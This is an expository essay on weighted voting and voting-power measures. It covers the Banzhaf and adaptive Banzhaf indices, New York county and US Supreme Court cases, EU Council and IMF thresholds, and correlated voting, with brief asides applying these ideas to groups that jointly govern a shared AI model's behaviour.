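In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals reviewed new plans from two upstate counties, Washington and Saratoga. Each town in these counties had previously cast one vote, so in Washington County the 426 people of Dresden had as much say as the 11,012 people of Kingsbury. Washington County proposed one vote for every 279 residents, with extra supervisors for any town that earned more than 15 votes. Kingsbury would have three supervisors with 13 votes each, and Dresden would have one supervisor with two votes.

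The court held that a legislator's power to change a result must roughly match the share of the population that the legislator represents. Votes roughly proportional to population were not enough for the court to approve the plans. If one legislator represents 60% of the people and casts 60% of the votes, that legislator has all the power whenever a simple majority decides. A plan is also invalid if a legislator who represents 5% of the people can never cast a decisive vote. Ideally, that legislator would have as much power as a member of a 20-seat board with equal votes.

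The court cared only about power that comes from the voting rules. It saw nothing unconstitutional in some legislators having more sway over their colleagues because of their expertise or reputation, and it held that a board's actual voting record was irrelevant. The weights alone did not show whether a plan met the standard, so the boards had to prove that their plans did with computer analyses. The court gave them 60 days to submit valid plans.

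Judge Breitel dissented. He thought that challengers should have to prove a plan unfair, and that counties should be free to experiment within reasonable limits. But he called a plan "patently defective" if it gave one populous town virtual power to enact or veto legislation through a single representative.

### The US Supreme Court's doubts

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the same mathematics in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971). Marion County, Indiana, elected eight state senators and 15 state representatives as a single district. Indiana residents argued that this gave the county's voters too much power compared with voters in smaller districts.

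The argument follows from the square-root law. Suppose one district elects one legislator, and another with ten times the population elects ten. A voter in the larger district has about 0.32 (1/√10) times the chance of deciding any one seat that a voter in the smaller district has. But the voter in the larger district helps to fill ten seats, and so has about 3.2 times the total power.

The justices did not dispute the mathematics but objected that it was theoretical, since the plaintiffs' own witness conceded that it ignored party, race and past voting. The plaintiffs also hadn't shown that any bill would have fared differently if Marion County had been divided into smaller districts.

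The Court returned to the Banzhaf method in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). New York City's Board of Estimate, which controlled land use and shared control of the budget, had 11 votes. The mayor and two other citywide officials cast two votes each, and the presidents of the five boroughs cast one each. Brooklyn, with 2.2 million people, had one vote, the same as Staten Island, with 350,000.

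The city defended this arrangement with the Banzhaf method, by which each borough president held 8.7% of the power on the board and each citywide official held 18.8%. To calculate a resident's power, the city divided each official's share by the square root of the number of people that official represented, then added the results for the resident's borough president and the three citywide officials. By this calculation, a Staten Islander had only about a third more power than a Brooklynite, even though Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island. The maximum deviation from equality was 30.8%, compared with 78% when the Court counted people per representative and included the citywide officials.

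The Court preferred the simpler count, which doesn't require calculating who decides elections. It held that a citizen who may vote for one representative is shortchanged if citizens in an equally large neighbouring district may vote for two. It repeated its 1971 criticism of the index and added that the index doesn't reflect how the board actually works. Justice Blackmun pointed out that even the 30.8% deviation given by the city's own measure was unconstitutionally large.

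The New York court excluded evidence about how boards actually vote, whereas the Supreme Court rejected the Banzhaf index for omitting such evidence. But the Supreme Court's own approach, counting people per representative, also ignores party, race and voting habits. The Court conceded that this approach might be imperfect but said it at least guarantees districts of roughly equal size. The Court's criticism is therefore a good reason not to treat the index as a forecast, but a weaker reason to prefer counting people per representative.

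### Hempstead's majority

Nassau County had a problem like the New York court's 60% example. The town of Hempstead had about 56% of the county's people and two supervisors. If the county made votes proportional to population and let a simple majority decide, those two supervisors could pass anything they agreed on.

The county solved this by requiring more than a simple majority. A computer analyst examined over 2,000 combinations of weights and thresholds, and the board chose a plan that gave Hempstead 70 of 130 votes but required 71 to pass a measure. In *Franklin v. Krause* (1973), the New York Court of Appeals accepted the plan. Glen Cove's share of the power was 3.8 percentage points above its share of the population, and North Hempstead's was 3.5 points below. The court added these figures and found the total of 7.3 points tolerable.

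A revised plan in 1982 had 108 votes and required 65 to pass a measure. The county calculated each supervisor's power separately, then added the two Hempstead figures together. The last column below is a new calculation from the same votes, assuming the two Hempstead supervisors always vote together.

| | Votes | Share of population | Power if all six vote independently | Power if Hempstead votes as a bloc |
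|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 30 + 28 | 55.9% | 53.8% | 70% |
| Oyster Bay | 22 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 10% |
| North Hempstead | 15 | 16.5% | 17.3% | 10% |
| Long Beach | 7 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Glen Cove | 6 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

If the supervisors vote independently, Glen Cove's power matches its population almost exactly. But if Hempstead's supervisors vote together, they have 58 votes and need only seven more to win. Long Beach has seven votes and Glen Cove has six, so Glen Cove becomes a dummy, meaning its vote can never change the outcome. The plan was meant to guarantee that no town or city would be a dummy.

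Eight residents challenged the plan in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993). They said that the Hempstead supervisors usually, if not always, voted together. Banzhaf agreed that Hempstead's power was not the sum of its two supervisors' power. He wrote to the court that the county had misapplied his index, and that the plan would have been unconstitutional even if the county had applied the index correctly.

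The two sides also measured unfairness differently. The county added up gaps in percentage points and reported a total deviation of about 5%. The plaintiffs' expert, a professor of politics, measured each gap relative to the municipality's population and got 136%. Long Beach's share of the power, for example, was 3.2 percentage points above its share of the population, which made it more than double what its population justified. The relative measure is more informative for small groups, because Glen Cove could lose all its power and the gap would be only 1.9 points.

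The district court ruled that weighted voting as Nassau used it violated the Constitution. Part of its reasoning is weak. The court divided the county's population by six, the number of supervisors, and found that Hempstead's population exceeded this average by 235%. This calculation ignored the weights and Hempstead's second supervisor, so any weighted plan for these towns would have failed the same test.

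The court's better argument was that the county had no good threshold to choose. With a simple majority of 55 votes, Hempstead's 58 would decide everything. With 65, Hempstead's representatives could not pass anything on their own, even though they represented a majority of the county's people. Different weights wouldn't have removed this difficulty. If each municipality votes as a bloc and a proposal needs Hempstead and either Oyster Bay or North Hempstead, the Banzhaf shares are 60% for Hempstead and 20% for each of the other two, fairly close to their shares of the population. But Hempstead then has a veto, and the votes of Long Beach and Glen Cove never affect the outcome.

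The judge also objected that most citizens could not understand the system and that only experts could check it.

### Victor's veto

The 1993 ruling concerned only Nassau, and 16 other New York counties still use weighted voting. In *Redistricting II* (2022), the New York State Association of Counties continues to tell its members that weights must follow Banzhaf power and not just population. The required adjustments are often modest. For example, Kinderhook has 13.7% of Columbia County's people and 12.5% of the votes, according to the association's *Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems*.

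Ontario County, near Rochester, has 21 supervisors. It commissioned a researcher who worked on *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* to calculate four sets of weights, one for decisions by simple majority and the others for decisions that needed three fifths, two thirds or three quarters of the votes. For three-quarters decisions, de Raaij and colleagues found weights that matched power to population almost perfectly, but they gave the Town of Victor 26.5% of the weight. Victor has 14.1% of the people, and the next largest town has 12.6%.

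Any member with more than a quarter of the weight can block a proposal that needs three quarters. Victor's one supervisor could therefore block a proposal that the representatives of the other 86% of residents all support. The plan meets the standard that the New York court set in 1967, but it has the kind of veto that Judge Breitel called defective.

This happens because the Banzhaf index assumes that supervisors vote by coin toss. If 21 equal towns tossed coins, at least 16 would vote yes only about 1.3% of the time. A proposal would almost always fail by a wide margin, so Victor's vote would rarely make a difference. A veto adds little to Victor's power on this index, because most proposals the town could block would fail anyway. Heavy voters lose part of their advantage when the quota is far above half, so Victor needs much more than 14.1% of the weight to get 14.1% of the power.

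Real boards don't usually reject proposals by wide margins. If supervisors vote on a proposal only when it has a reasonable chance of passing, Victor's veto matters far more often than the index implies.

### The adaptive Banzhaf index

As a remedy, de Raaij and colleagues propose assuming that each voter votes yes with a probability equal to the quota. When a proposal needs three quarters of the weight, each supervisor is assumed to vote yes 75% of the time. In the example with 21 equal towns, about 57% of proposals then pass, and many votes are close. The assumption follows a remark in Banzhaf's 1965 article that the test of a legislator's power comes when the others are closely divided.

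The adaptive Banzhaf measure for voter i is

ψᵢ = Σ q^s · (1 − q)^(n−1−s),

where q is the quota as a share of the total weight, n is the number of voters, and the sum runs over the sets S of other voters for which i is pivotal, with s the number of voters in S. Dividing by the total for all voters gives the index. At q = ½, every set has the same probability, and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf measure.

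The paper's example has three voters with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a proposal needs more than 0.6 of the total weight to pass. The first voter is pivotal only if the third votes yes and the second votes no. Likewise, the second is pivotal only if the third votes yes and the first votes no. The third is pivotal if at least one of the others votes yes.

| | Ordinary measure | Ordinary index | Adaptive measure | Adaptive index |
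|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1/4 | 20% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 18% |
| Second voter | 1/4 | 20% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 18% |
| Third voter | 3/4 | 60% | 2 × 0.24 + 0.6² = 0.84 | 64% |

The third voter has a veto, which counts for more under the adaptive index because the other voters say yes more often. A town with a veto therefore needs less weight to reach a given power target. The adaptive index doesn't always bring power closer to weight, however. In this example, the third voter has half the weight, but its power rises from 60% to 64%.

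Oddly, raising the quota from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the third voter's adaptive index to 68%, even though the same combinations of voters can pass a proposal. De Raaij and colleagues consider this harmless when a law fixes the quota in advance, and the effect shrinks as the number of voters grows.

Their main argument for the adaptive Banzhaf index is a uniqueness theorem. Among indices that count pivotal votes under the assumption that all voters decide independently by the same rule, this index is the only one for which the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights at every quota as the number of voters grows. The theorem requires each weight to keep recurring at a stable rate, in addition to Lindner and Machover's condition on common divisors.

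Ordinary Banzhaf power follows weight at a quota of one half because the quota falls at the flat top of the bell curve. Setting the probability of a yes vote to q moves the flat top to the quota, so power follows weight there for the same reason.

The theorem also weakens the case for using the index. On a board with many towns of similar size, adaptive power is nearly proportional to weight, so weights based on it will be close to population shares. A county could use population shares directly and get nearly the same result without hiring an expert. The calculation is more useful on small boards, where either index can detect dummies.

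### Can the new index still produce undeserved vetoes?

De Raaij and colleagues call a veto undeserved if a voter's target share of the power, such as its share of the population, is below the share of the weight needed for a veto. They measure veto distortion by dividing the share needed for a veto by the target share. For Victor, this is 0.25/0.141, or about 1.8.

They prove that for any quota between one half and one, and any fixed probability of voting yes, there are populations for which the best weights give a veto to a voter with an arbitrarily small share of the people. The result also covers the adaptive index. The proof constructs games in which a voter has a veto but almost no measured power, then sets each voter's target equal to its power in that game. That game's weights match the targets exactly, so no other weights can do better.

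For the adaptive index, these examples need delicately balanced weights that are unlikely in practice. De Raaij and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that random targets would almost never produce much veto distortion.

Their tests on real counties support the conjecture. Using the 2020 census, they calculated weights for all 16 counties at a three-quarters quota. Their search started from population shares and repeatedly adjusted one town's weight to bring its power closer to its population, stopping after 1,000 steps without improvement. They confirmed the pattern on small boards with an exact method.

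In all 16 counties, the ordinary index gave the largest town more weight than its share of the population, in some cases more than twice as much. This gave the largest town an undeserved veto in seven counties. The adaptive index gave the largest town slightly less than its share in every county, so none got an undeserved veto. Its result for Hamilton County is questionable, because the largest town has just over a quarter of the people but its weight is just too small for a veto.

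These results show that the adaptive index produces weights that look fairer, but not that supervisors vote yes 75% of the time on decisions that need three quarters of the votes. Showing that would require voting records, which the New York court declared irrelevant and the US Supreme Court thought essential. A county might still be able to use the index under current law, since the 1967 ruling refers to the "mathematical possibility" of casting a decisive vote without specifying how likely a yes vote should be.

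### Choosing between fair weights and fair power

Under Nassau County's early plans, a member could have a tenth of the votes and no power, so a weight that looked fair did not guarantee influence. Ontario County's plan matched power to population, but only by giving one town nearly twice its share of the weight. A developer could also have to choose between matching weight to population and matching power to population if, for example, changing a model's default behaviour required the approval of groups with three quarters of the weight.

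A limit on how far any group's weight may exceed its population share would work better than a ban on undeserved vetoes. If Victor's weight fell from 26.5% to 24.9%, it would formally lose its veto, but the other 20 towns would have only 75.1% of the weight, so they would still have to vote unanimously to pass anything without Victor. If weights were limited to 1.2 times population share, Victor would have at most 16.9% of the weight and would need allies with another 8.1% to block a proposal, but its Banzhaf power would fall below its share of the population.

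The conflict is much smaller at a simple majority. De Raaij and colleagues prove that undeserved vetoes can't occur if half the weight is enough to pass a proposal. Any voter with a veto would then have more than half the weight, so they could also pass proposals alone and would have all the power. No set of best-matching weights gives all the power to a voter whose target is half or less. But a simple majority doesn't help when one group has most of the people, as Hempstead did, and votes as a bloc.

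## The EU Council and the IMF: how the threshold changes what a weight is worth

Ontario County could calculate new weights for each threshold. International bodies usually can't, because treaties or financial contributions fix their members' weights. The threshold for passing a proposal (the quota of a weighted voting game) then determines how much power each weight gives. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, illustrate this with three voters whose weights are 4, 2 and 1. These are the voters' shares of power on the Shapley–Shubik index:

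| Threshold | Weight 4 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A weight of 2 can be worth nothing, as much as a weight of 1, or as much as a weight of 4.

### The dispute over the Nice weights

In the Council of the European Union, each member country is represented by one minister, who casts its votes. The Treaty of Nice (2001) set the votes for a union that was about to grow to 25 members. Germany, France, Britain and Italy got 29 votes each, Spain and Poland got 27 each, and Malta got three. A proposal needed 232 of the 321 votes, or about 72%. It also needed the support of most member countries and of countries with 62% of the union's population, but a coalition with enough votes almost always met these two conditions.

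Germany had more than twice Poland's population but only two more votes. A draft EU constitution of 2003 abolished the votes and required only a majority of the countries, representing at least 60% of the population. A summit in Brussels then failed, mainly because governments could not agree on this change. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, calculated each country's share of Banzhaf power under both rules and under an alternative of their own, with weights proportional to the square root of population:

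| | Population | Votes under Nice | Power under Nice | Power under the draft constitution | Power with square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 13.4% | 10.4% |
| France | 13.1% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Czech Republic | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The draft constitution's population test gave more power to the four largest countries, and its count of countries gave more to the smallest. The countries in between lost power, Poland and Spain most of all. But the Nice rule had a serious weakness, since only 3.6% of possible coalitions could pass a proposal, compared with 22.5% under the draft.

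### Poland's case for the square root

The press called Życzkowski and Słomczyński's plan the Jagiellonian Compromise, after the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, where they worked. According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about 50 scientists supported it in an open letter to EU governments in 2004. Poland's government pressed for square-root weights in the 2007 negotiations that led to the Treaty of Lisbon, but did not get them. The plan would have given Poland more power than the draft constitution did, but less than it had under the Treaty of Nice.

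Part of the case was the square-root law, under which such weights give every citizen of the union equal power. A later paper, *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011), adds an argument about minorities. A minister who votes with the majority at home overrules the minority, so the vote represents only the difference in size between the two groups. If each of N citizens votes by coin toss, the average difference is about √(2N/π), which is proportional to the square root of the population.

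Życzkowski and Słomczyński give the example of a union with one country of 49 million people, three of 16 million and three of one million. In the largest country 25 million people support a proposal, as do two thirds of the people in each of the smallest, but three quarters of the people in each middle-sized country oppose it, so 39% of all citizens are in favour. Four of the seven countries, with 52% of the population, vote yes, so the proposal would pass under a double majority rule with both thresholds at one half. With square-root weights of 7, 4 and 1, the yes side has 10 of 22 votes and loses. They concede that every system of block votes sometimes overrules a majority of citizens, but claim that square-root weights with a threshold of one half do so least on average.

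That claim depends heavily on treating votes as coin tosses. For Germany's 82.5 million people, the formula gives an average difference between the two sides of about 7,200, and for Malta's 400,000 about 500. Real differences are often far larger. If every country typically split 55 to 45, the difference would be a tenth of its population, and the weights should be proportional to population instead. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that correlated opinions weaken the square-root law, but they argue that changing correlations are hard to build into a lasting rule and tend to weaken over time. This defence is reasonable for a treaty but poor for a developer with recent data on how much opinions differ within and between groups.

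### Calculating a threshold

The more useful part of the plan for other settings is its method of choosing the threshold. If everyone votes by coin toss and the weights sum to one, the bell curve for the total yes weight has its centre at ½ and a standard deviation of ½√(Σw²). Two things keep a voter's power from being exactly proportional to its weight. A heavy voter is pivotal over a wide stretch of the curve, across which the height changes, and the curve for the remaining voters is narrower without that voter's weight. Both effects depend on how the curve bends, and they nearly vanish where it is straight. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre, so the best threshold is

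q = ½ + ½√(Σw²).

Below this threshold, the heaviest voters have a larger share of the power than of the weight, and above it they have a smaller one. With square-root weights, the formula gave a threshold of 62% for the 25 EU countries, and at that threshold each country's power matched its weight to within about 0.01 percentage points. About 16% of coalitions could pass a proposal, because the threshold is one standard deviation above the average coalition's weight and about 16% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point.

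The formula works for any weights, provided there are many voters and none has too much weight. It doesn't work for three voters, A, B and C, with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The formula gives a threshold of 85%, which A and B can reach only by voting together, so C's vote never changes the outcome.

### The rule that the EU adopted

The Treaty of Lisbon kept the double majority but raised its thresholds from November 2014. A proposal needs support from 55% of the countries, currently 15 of 27, which must together have at least 65% of the population. Petróczy and Csató calculated each country's current power with the Shapley–Shubik index because they expect governments' opinions to move together. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) used the Banzhaf index for the same 27 countries, with slightly older population figures.

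| | Population | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| France | 15.2% | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Romania | 4.3% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Belgium | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Germany therefore has roughly the power its population justifies by one index and far less by the other. By both indices, Poland's share of power is below its share of the population and Malta's is well above.

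In September 2023, a Franco-German working group suggested setting both the country and population thresholds at 60%, but it did not examine the effect on voting power. Petróczy and Csató find that the change would shift power strongly toward small countries. It would also cut the share of coalitions that can pass a proposal from about 13.2% to 8.4%, since a proposal would need 17 countries instead of 15. If the EU instead required 14 countries with 61% of the population, that share would rise to 20.8%, and no country would lose more than 2% of its current power. The EU could therefore make decisions much easier without redistributing much power, but only by adjusting both thresholds together.

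### When a member leaves

Britain's departure increased every remaining country's share of the population and of the countries. One would expect each to gain power, but Kirsch and colleagues found that the eight smallest lost some. These are the changes in countries' shares of Banzhaf power:

| | Actual rule, 15 countries needed | If 16 countries were still needed | With square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
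| Germany | +16.7% | −2.7% | +8.8% |
| Poland | +28.9% | +11.5% | +8.9% |
| Belgium | +4.1% | +9.9% | +8.9% |
| Malta | −4.4% | +24.4% | +8.9% |

The small countries' losses come from rounding. With 28 members, 55% was 15.4 countries, so a proposal needed 16. With 27 members it is 14.85, so a proposal needs 15. Small countries get most of their power from this requirement on the number of countries, which became easier to meet without them. If another country left, a proposal would still need 15, and large countries would lose power while small ones gained it.

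Poland's large gain is less certain. It arises from the population test and the small number of large countries. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Poland gains only 10.5% and Germany gains 20.1%.

A departure can even leave small voters with no power. Kirsch and colleagues consider one voter with weight 3 and three voters with weight 1, where three votes are enough to pass a proposal. The small voters can pass a proposal together, and each has 10% of the Banzhaf power. If one of them leaves and the threshold stays at 3, or falls proportionally to 2.5, the other two can never affect a decision. A developer who needs the consent of a fixed share of groups should therefore recalculate everyone's power when a group withdraws, even if the remaining groups' weights and the percentage required stay the same.

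### The IMF's 85% rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, has 191 members. Each has the same number of basic votes, plus further votes in proportion to its financial stake. The IMF calls this stake a "quota", which is unrelated to the threshold for passing a proposal. Most decisions need a simple majority, but some important ones need 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, so it can block any proposal that needs 85%. Japan, the next largest member, has 6.14%.

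The Banzhaf index barely reflects this veto. Dennis Leech calculated in 2002 that the United States held 17.5% of the votes on the IMF's Executive Board but only 6.5% of the power under the 85% rule. As de Raaij and colleagues report, he estimated that it would have needed 67.5% of the votes for its power to reach 17.5%. With that many votes, it could block any proposal and would need little more than half of the remaining votes to pass one, which few people would describe as only 17.5% of the power.

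If the weights are hard to change, the IMF could change the threshold. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated all 191 members' shares of Banzhaf power on the Board of Governors for every whole-number threshold from 50% to 87%. These are some of the results:

| | Votes | Power at 50% | Power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
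| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Ethiopia | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

Petróczy then measured the gap between power and votes in several ways. The sum of the absolute differences was smallest at a threshold of 59%, while the other measures, including the largest ratio between any member's power and votes, showed the smallest gap at 58%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, no member's power differs from its votes by more than 2.7% in relative terms, and 26% of coalitions can pass a proposal. The general formula above gives 61%, which is close given that one member is much larger than the rest. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, also found that Banzhaf shares were sensitive to the threshold.

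The recommendation makes sense for decisions that now need a simple majority, where the United States has a considerably larger share of the power than of the votes. For decisions that now need 85%, lowering the threshold to 58% would raise the American share of Banzhaf power from 2.9% to 16.9%, but it would also abolish the American veto. The US government is very unlikely to regard that as a gain.

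### The power to block and the power to initiate

James Coleman's distinction between two kinds of power explains the odd result. A voter's power to block is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without that voter. Its power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if that voter joined. If A is the share of all coalitions that win and ψ is the voter's Banzhaf measure, then

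power to block = ψ / (2A) and power to initiate = ψ / (2(1 − A)).

Życzkowski and Słomczyński point out that a voter's power to block and power to initiate are both proportional to the Banzhaf index, so under any one rule they rank the voters in the same order. The index therefore reflects both powers, although people sometimes claim it measures only blocking. But it hides how the balance between the two changes from one rule to another.

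Suppose nine groups share a model, and any change to it needs the consent of group V and a set number of groups in total, including V:

| | Groups needed | Banzhaf index | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5 of 9 | 37% | 100% | 47% |
| Each other group | 5 of 9 | 8% | 21% | 10% |
| V | 8 of 9 | 14% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Each other group | 8 of 9 | 11% | 78% | 1.4% |

V has the same veto under both rules, but its index falls from 37% to 14%. When a change needs eight groups, the other groups can nearly always block it too, and hardly any group can get a change through. The index compares V with the other groups, so it doesn't show that V can still block any change.

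The same thing happens at the IMF, where the United States and Japan have the same index. No coalition can reach 85% without the United States. If members vote by coin toss, the few coalitions that reach 85% almost always do so by a small margin, so nearly all of them would also fail without Japan's 6%.

In practice, members don't vote by coin toss, and the American veto matters much more than Japan's votes. In December 2023, the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's financial stake, which would leave relative shares almost unchanged. The increase takes effect only when members with 85% of the total stake have consented. In April 2025, 109 members with 70.22% of the total had consented, by the IMF's count. By late October, 132 had consented, but they held only 72.78%, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The United States has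 17.42%, so the others could reach only 82.58% even if they all consented.

In May 2026, the IMF extended the deadline by another six months. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October the US Treasury Secretary said his government was still working to get approval from Congress. He also wants a new formula for setting members' stakes in later reviews. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reports that a new formula could increase Ethiopia's share, and that the G-24, a group of developing countries, wants protection for small members. The United States will keep its veto unless its share falls below 15% or the threshold changes.

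Under the Treaty of Lisbon, at least four countries must oppose a proposal in the EU Council to block it. This condition barely changes power indices, and Petróczy and Csató ignore it because it affects only 21 of more than 67 million blocking coalitions. But 14 of those 21 consist of Germany, France and one other country, according to the paper's population figures. Without the condition, Germany and France could block a proposal with Denmark as their only ally. If Germany and France often vote together, the condition matters much more than a count of coalitions implies.

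For a shared AI model, the value of a veto depends on what happens when no proposal passes. If the model then stays as it is, a veto is most valuable to a group that already likes the model. A group that the model serves badly can use a veto only to bargain for changes. The developer could reverse this by making a behaviour lapse unless the groups renew it. One group could then remove the behaviour by vetoing its renewal.

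Training can also favour blocking without a formal vote. Under the minimum rule, which counts only the lowest group's score, any group can lower a response's reward as far as its scoring scale allows, but only the lowest-scoring group can raise it, and only up to the next-lowest score. The rule may suit requests for dangerous instructions, where one group's serious objection could be reason enough to refuse. It suits questions of taste less well, because one group's mild dislike can outweigh every other group's enthusiasm.

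## Can a group's influence be known without looking at what the groups want?

The Banzhaf index assigns the United States and Japan equal power under the IMF's 85% rule. It uses only the voting weights and the threshold, and ignores what members want and who their allies are. Its defenders consider this a strength, at least for judging constitutions.

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, point out that the EU gave France and Italy equal votes but could not make them equally influential, because influence also depends on each government's interests and alliances. The equal votes only ensured that the rules treated them alike. Today's alliances are a poor guide for a treaty that may last for decades and cover subjects nobody foresees. Felsenthal and Machover add that even someone measuring actual influence can use the index as a benchmark to see how much alliances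 add or take away.

Some conclusions require no assumptions about preferences. Luxembourg was a dummy in 1958 because no combination of votes made it pivotal, whatever the six governments wanted. But calculating how often a voter is pivotal requires a probability for each combination. Felsenthal and Machover argue that, without information, all combinations should count as equally likely. Twenty voters can all vote yes in one way and split evenly in 184,756 ways, so giving those two results the same odds would be irrational.

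### What elections show

This assumption implies that large elections are usually very close, which can be checked against election results. If a million people vote by coin toss, the yes share falls between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time. The typical percentage margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. The square-root law depends on this shrinking margin, because one vote is more likely to be decisive in a close election.

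Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked whether larger elections are closer. They fitted a curve of the form c·n^α, where n is the number of voters, to the percentage margins in every US state's presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. α would be −0.5 if everyone voted by coin toss and 0 if size made no difference. The best fit was −0.16, so a state with 100 times as many voters as another had about half its percentage margin, compared with a tenth under coin-toss voting.

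Gelman and colleagues repeated the test on elections to US state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall it was roughly −0.1. This implies that fair weights are proportional to n^0.9. A state with 100 times the voters should then have 63 times the weight, compared with ten times under the square-root law. They conclude that proportional weights, which are simpler to explain, are basically fair.

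Shared swings in opinion explain the result. A recession or a scandal moves many voters at once, so California, which had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, doesn't behave like 38 independent Vermonts. To remove such swings, Gelman and colleagues shifted the votes in all congressional districts so that each year's national result was a tie, then assigned the districts at random to imaginary states. In these data α was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters tossed coins.

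When earlier critics called the coin-toss assumption unrealistic, Felsenthal and Machover replied that the measure exists to assess rules, not to describe how people vote. In *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (2007), Machover still considered the Jagiellonian Compromise ideal and did not discuss the election data.

Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing alliances. They note that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes for having lopsided elections. But a model can give every voter the same role without making all combinations of votes equally likely. For example, it can make neighbours likely to agree. They ask only that a general rule fit how people vote on average. This seems fair, since the pattern they found isn't a temporary alliance and appears in every electoral system they examined.

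*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which participants with blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power the researchers measured, while shares of the votes did not. But the researchers deliberately reduced outside political forces, so their results don't answer the objection that those forces undermine the square-root law.

### Members who think alike

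The election results led some theorists to build correlation into their models. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) look for the weights that keep a council's vote as close as possible, on average, to the whole population's vote. If groups vote independently of one another, each group's best weight is its average margin in votes, as in Życzkowski and Słomczyński's argument for the square root.

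Suppose a shared mood ζ, between −1 and 1, gives every member of a group the same probability, (1 + ζ)/2, of voting yes on a question. In a large group of N people, the margin is then close to |ζ|·N, so the best weights are proportional to population. Even a weak mood has this effect. In a group of a million, the average margin is about 800 votes if members vote by coin toss, but about 20,000 if each has a 51% chance of voting yes.

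Chance matters more in small panels of raters. If 100 raters vote by coin toss, the average margin is about 8 votes, whereas a 51% chance of each rater voting yes gives yes an expected lead of only 2 votes. Square-root weights could therefore suit small panels whose members barely lean either way. But if raters typically split 60 to 40, margins are roughly proportional to panel size, so the weights should also be proportional to panel size.

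Kirsch and Langner also consider voters who influence one another. If this influence is weak, margins grow but stay proportional to √N. Above a critical strength, margins become proportional to N. Letting raters discuss their answers could therefore change which weights are best. If a shared mood affects all the groups, their delegates nearly always vote the same way, and in large populations all weights work about equally well.

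The best weights also depend on the goal. According to Petróczy's summary, Beisbart and Bovens found that when a group's members have identical interests, maximising total welfare requires proportional weights, but equalising people's expected welfare requires giving every group the same weight.

### Groups that agree with one another

Correlation between groups can remove a group's influence entirely. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 49, 49 and 2, a label needs a total weight of 51 to win, and B and C always agree. Any two groups together reach 51, so a group is pivotal only when the other two disagree. A is therefore never pivotal, but B and C each are whenever A opposes them.

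This table gives each group's chance of being pivotal if every group votes yes half the time and the votes are otherwise independent:

| Pattern of agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B and C agree 90% of the time | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| B and C always agree | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B always agree | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All always agree | 0% | 0% | 0% |

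The Banzhaf measure is one half for every group in every row. Ingham and Kolodny object that such measures can't distinguish members of a persistent minority from anyone else, and A is a persistent minority when B and C always agree.

One alternative uses the actual pattern of votes. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as

P(proposal passes | voter says yes) − P(proposal passes | voter says no).

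When B and C always agree, the formula gives A a score of 0 and B and C a score of 1 each, although B and C are each pivotal only half the time. B's score includes the effect of C's vote as well as B's own. Even a dummy that always agreed with B would score 1.

Whether B deserves that credit depends on why B and C agree. If C copies B, a change in B's feedback also changes C's, so B controls the result. If they only have the same preferences, B's feedback could change while C's stays the same. Voting records alone may not be enough to tell which is true.

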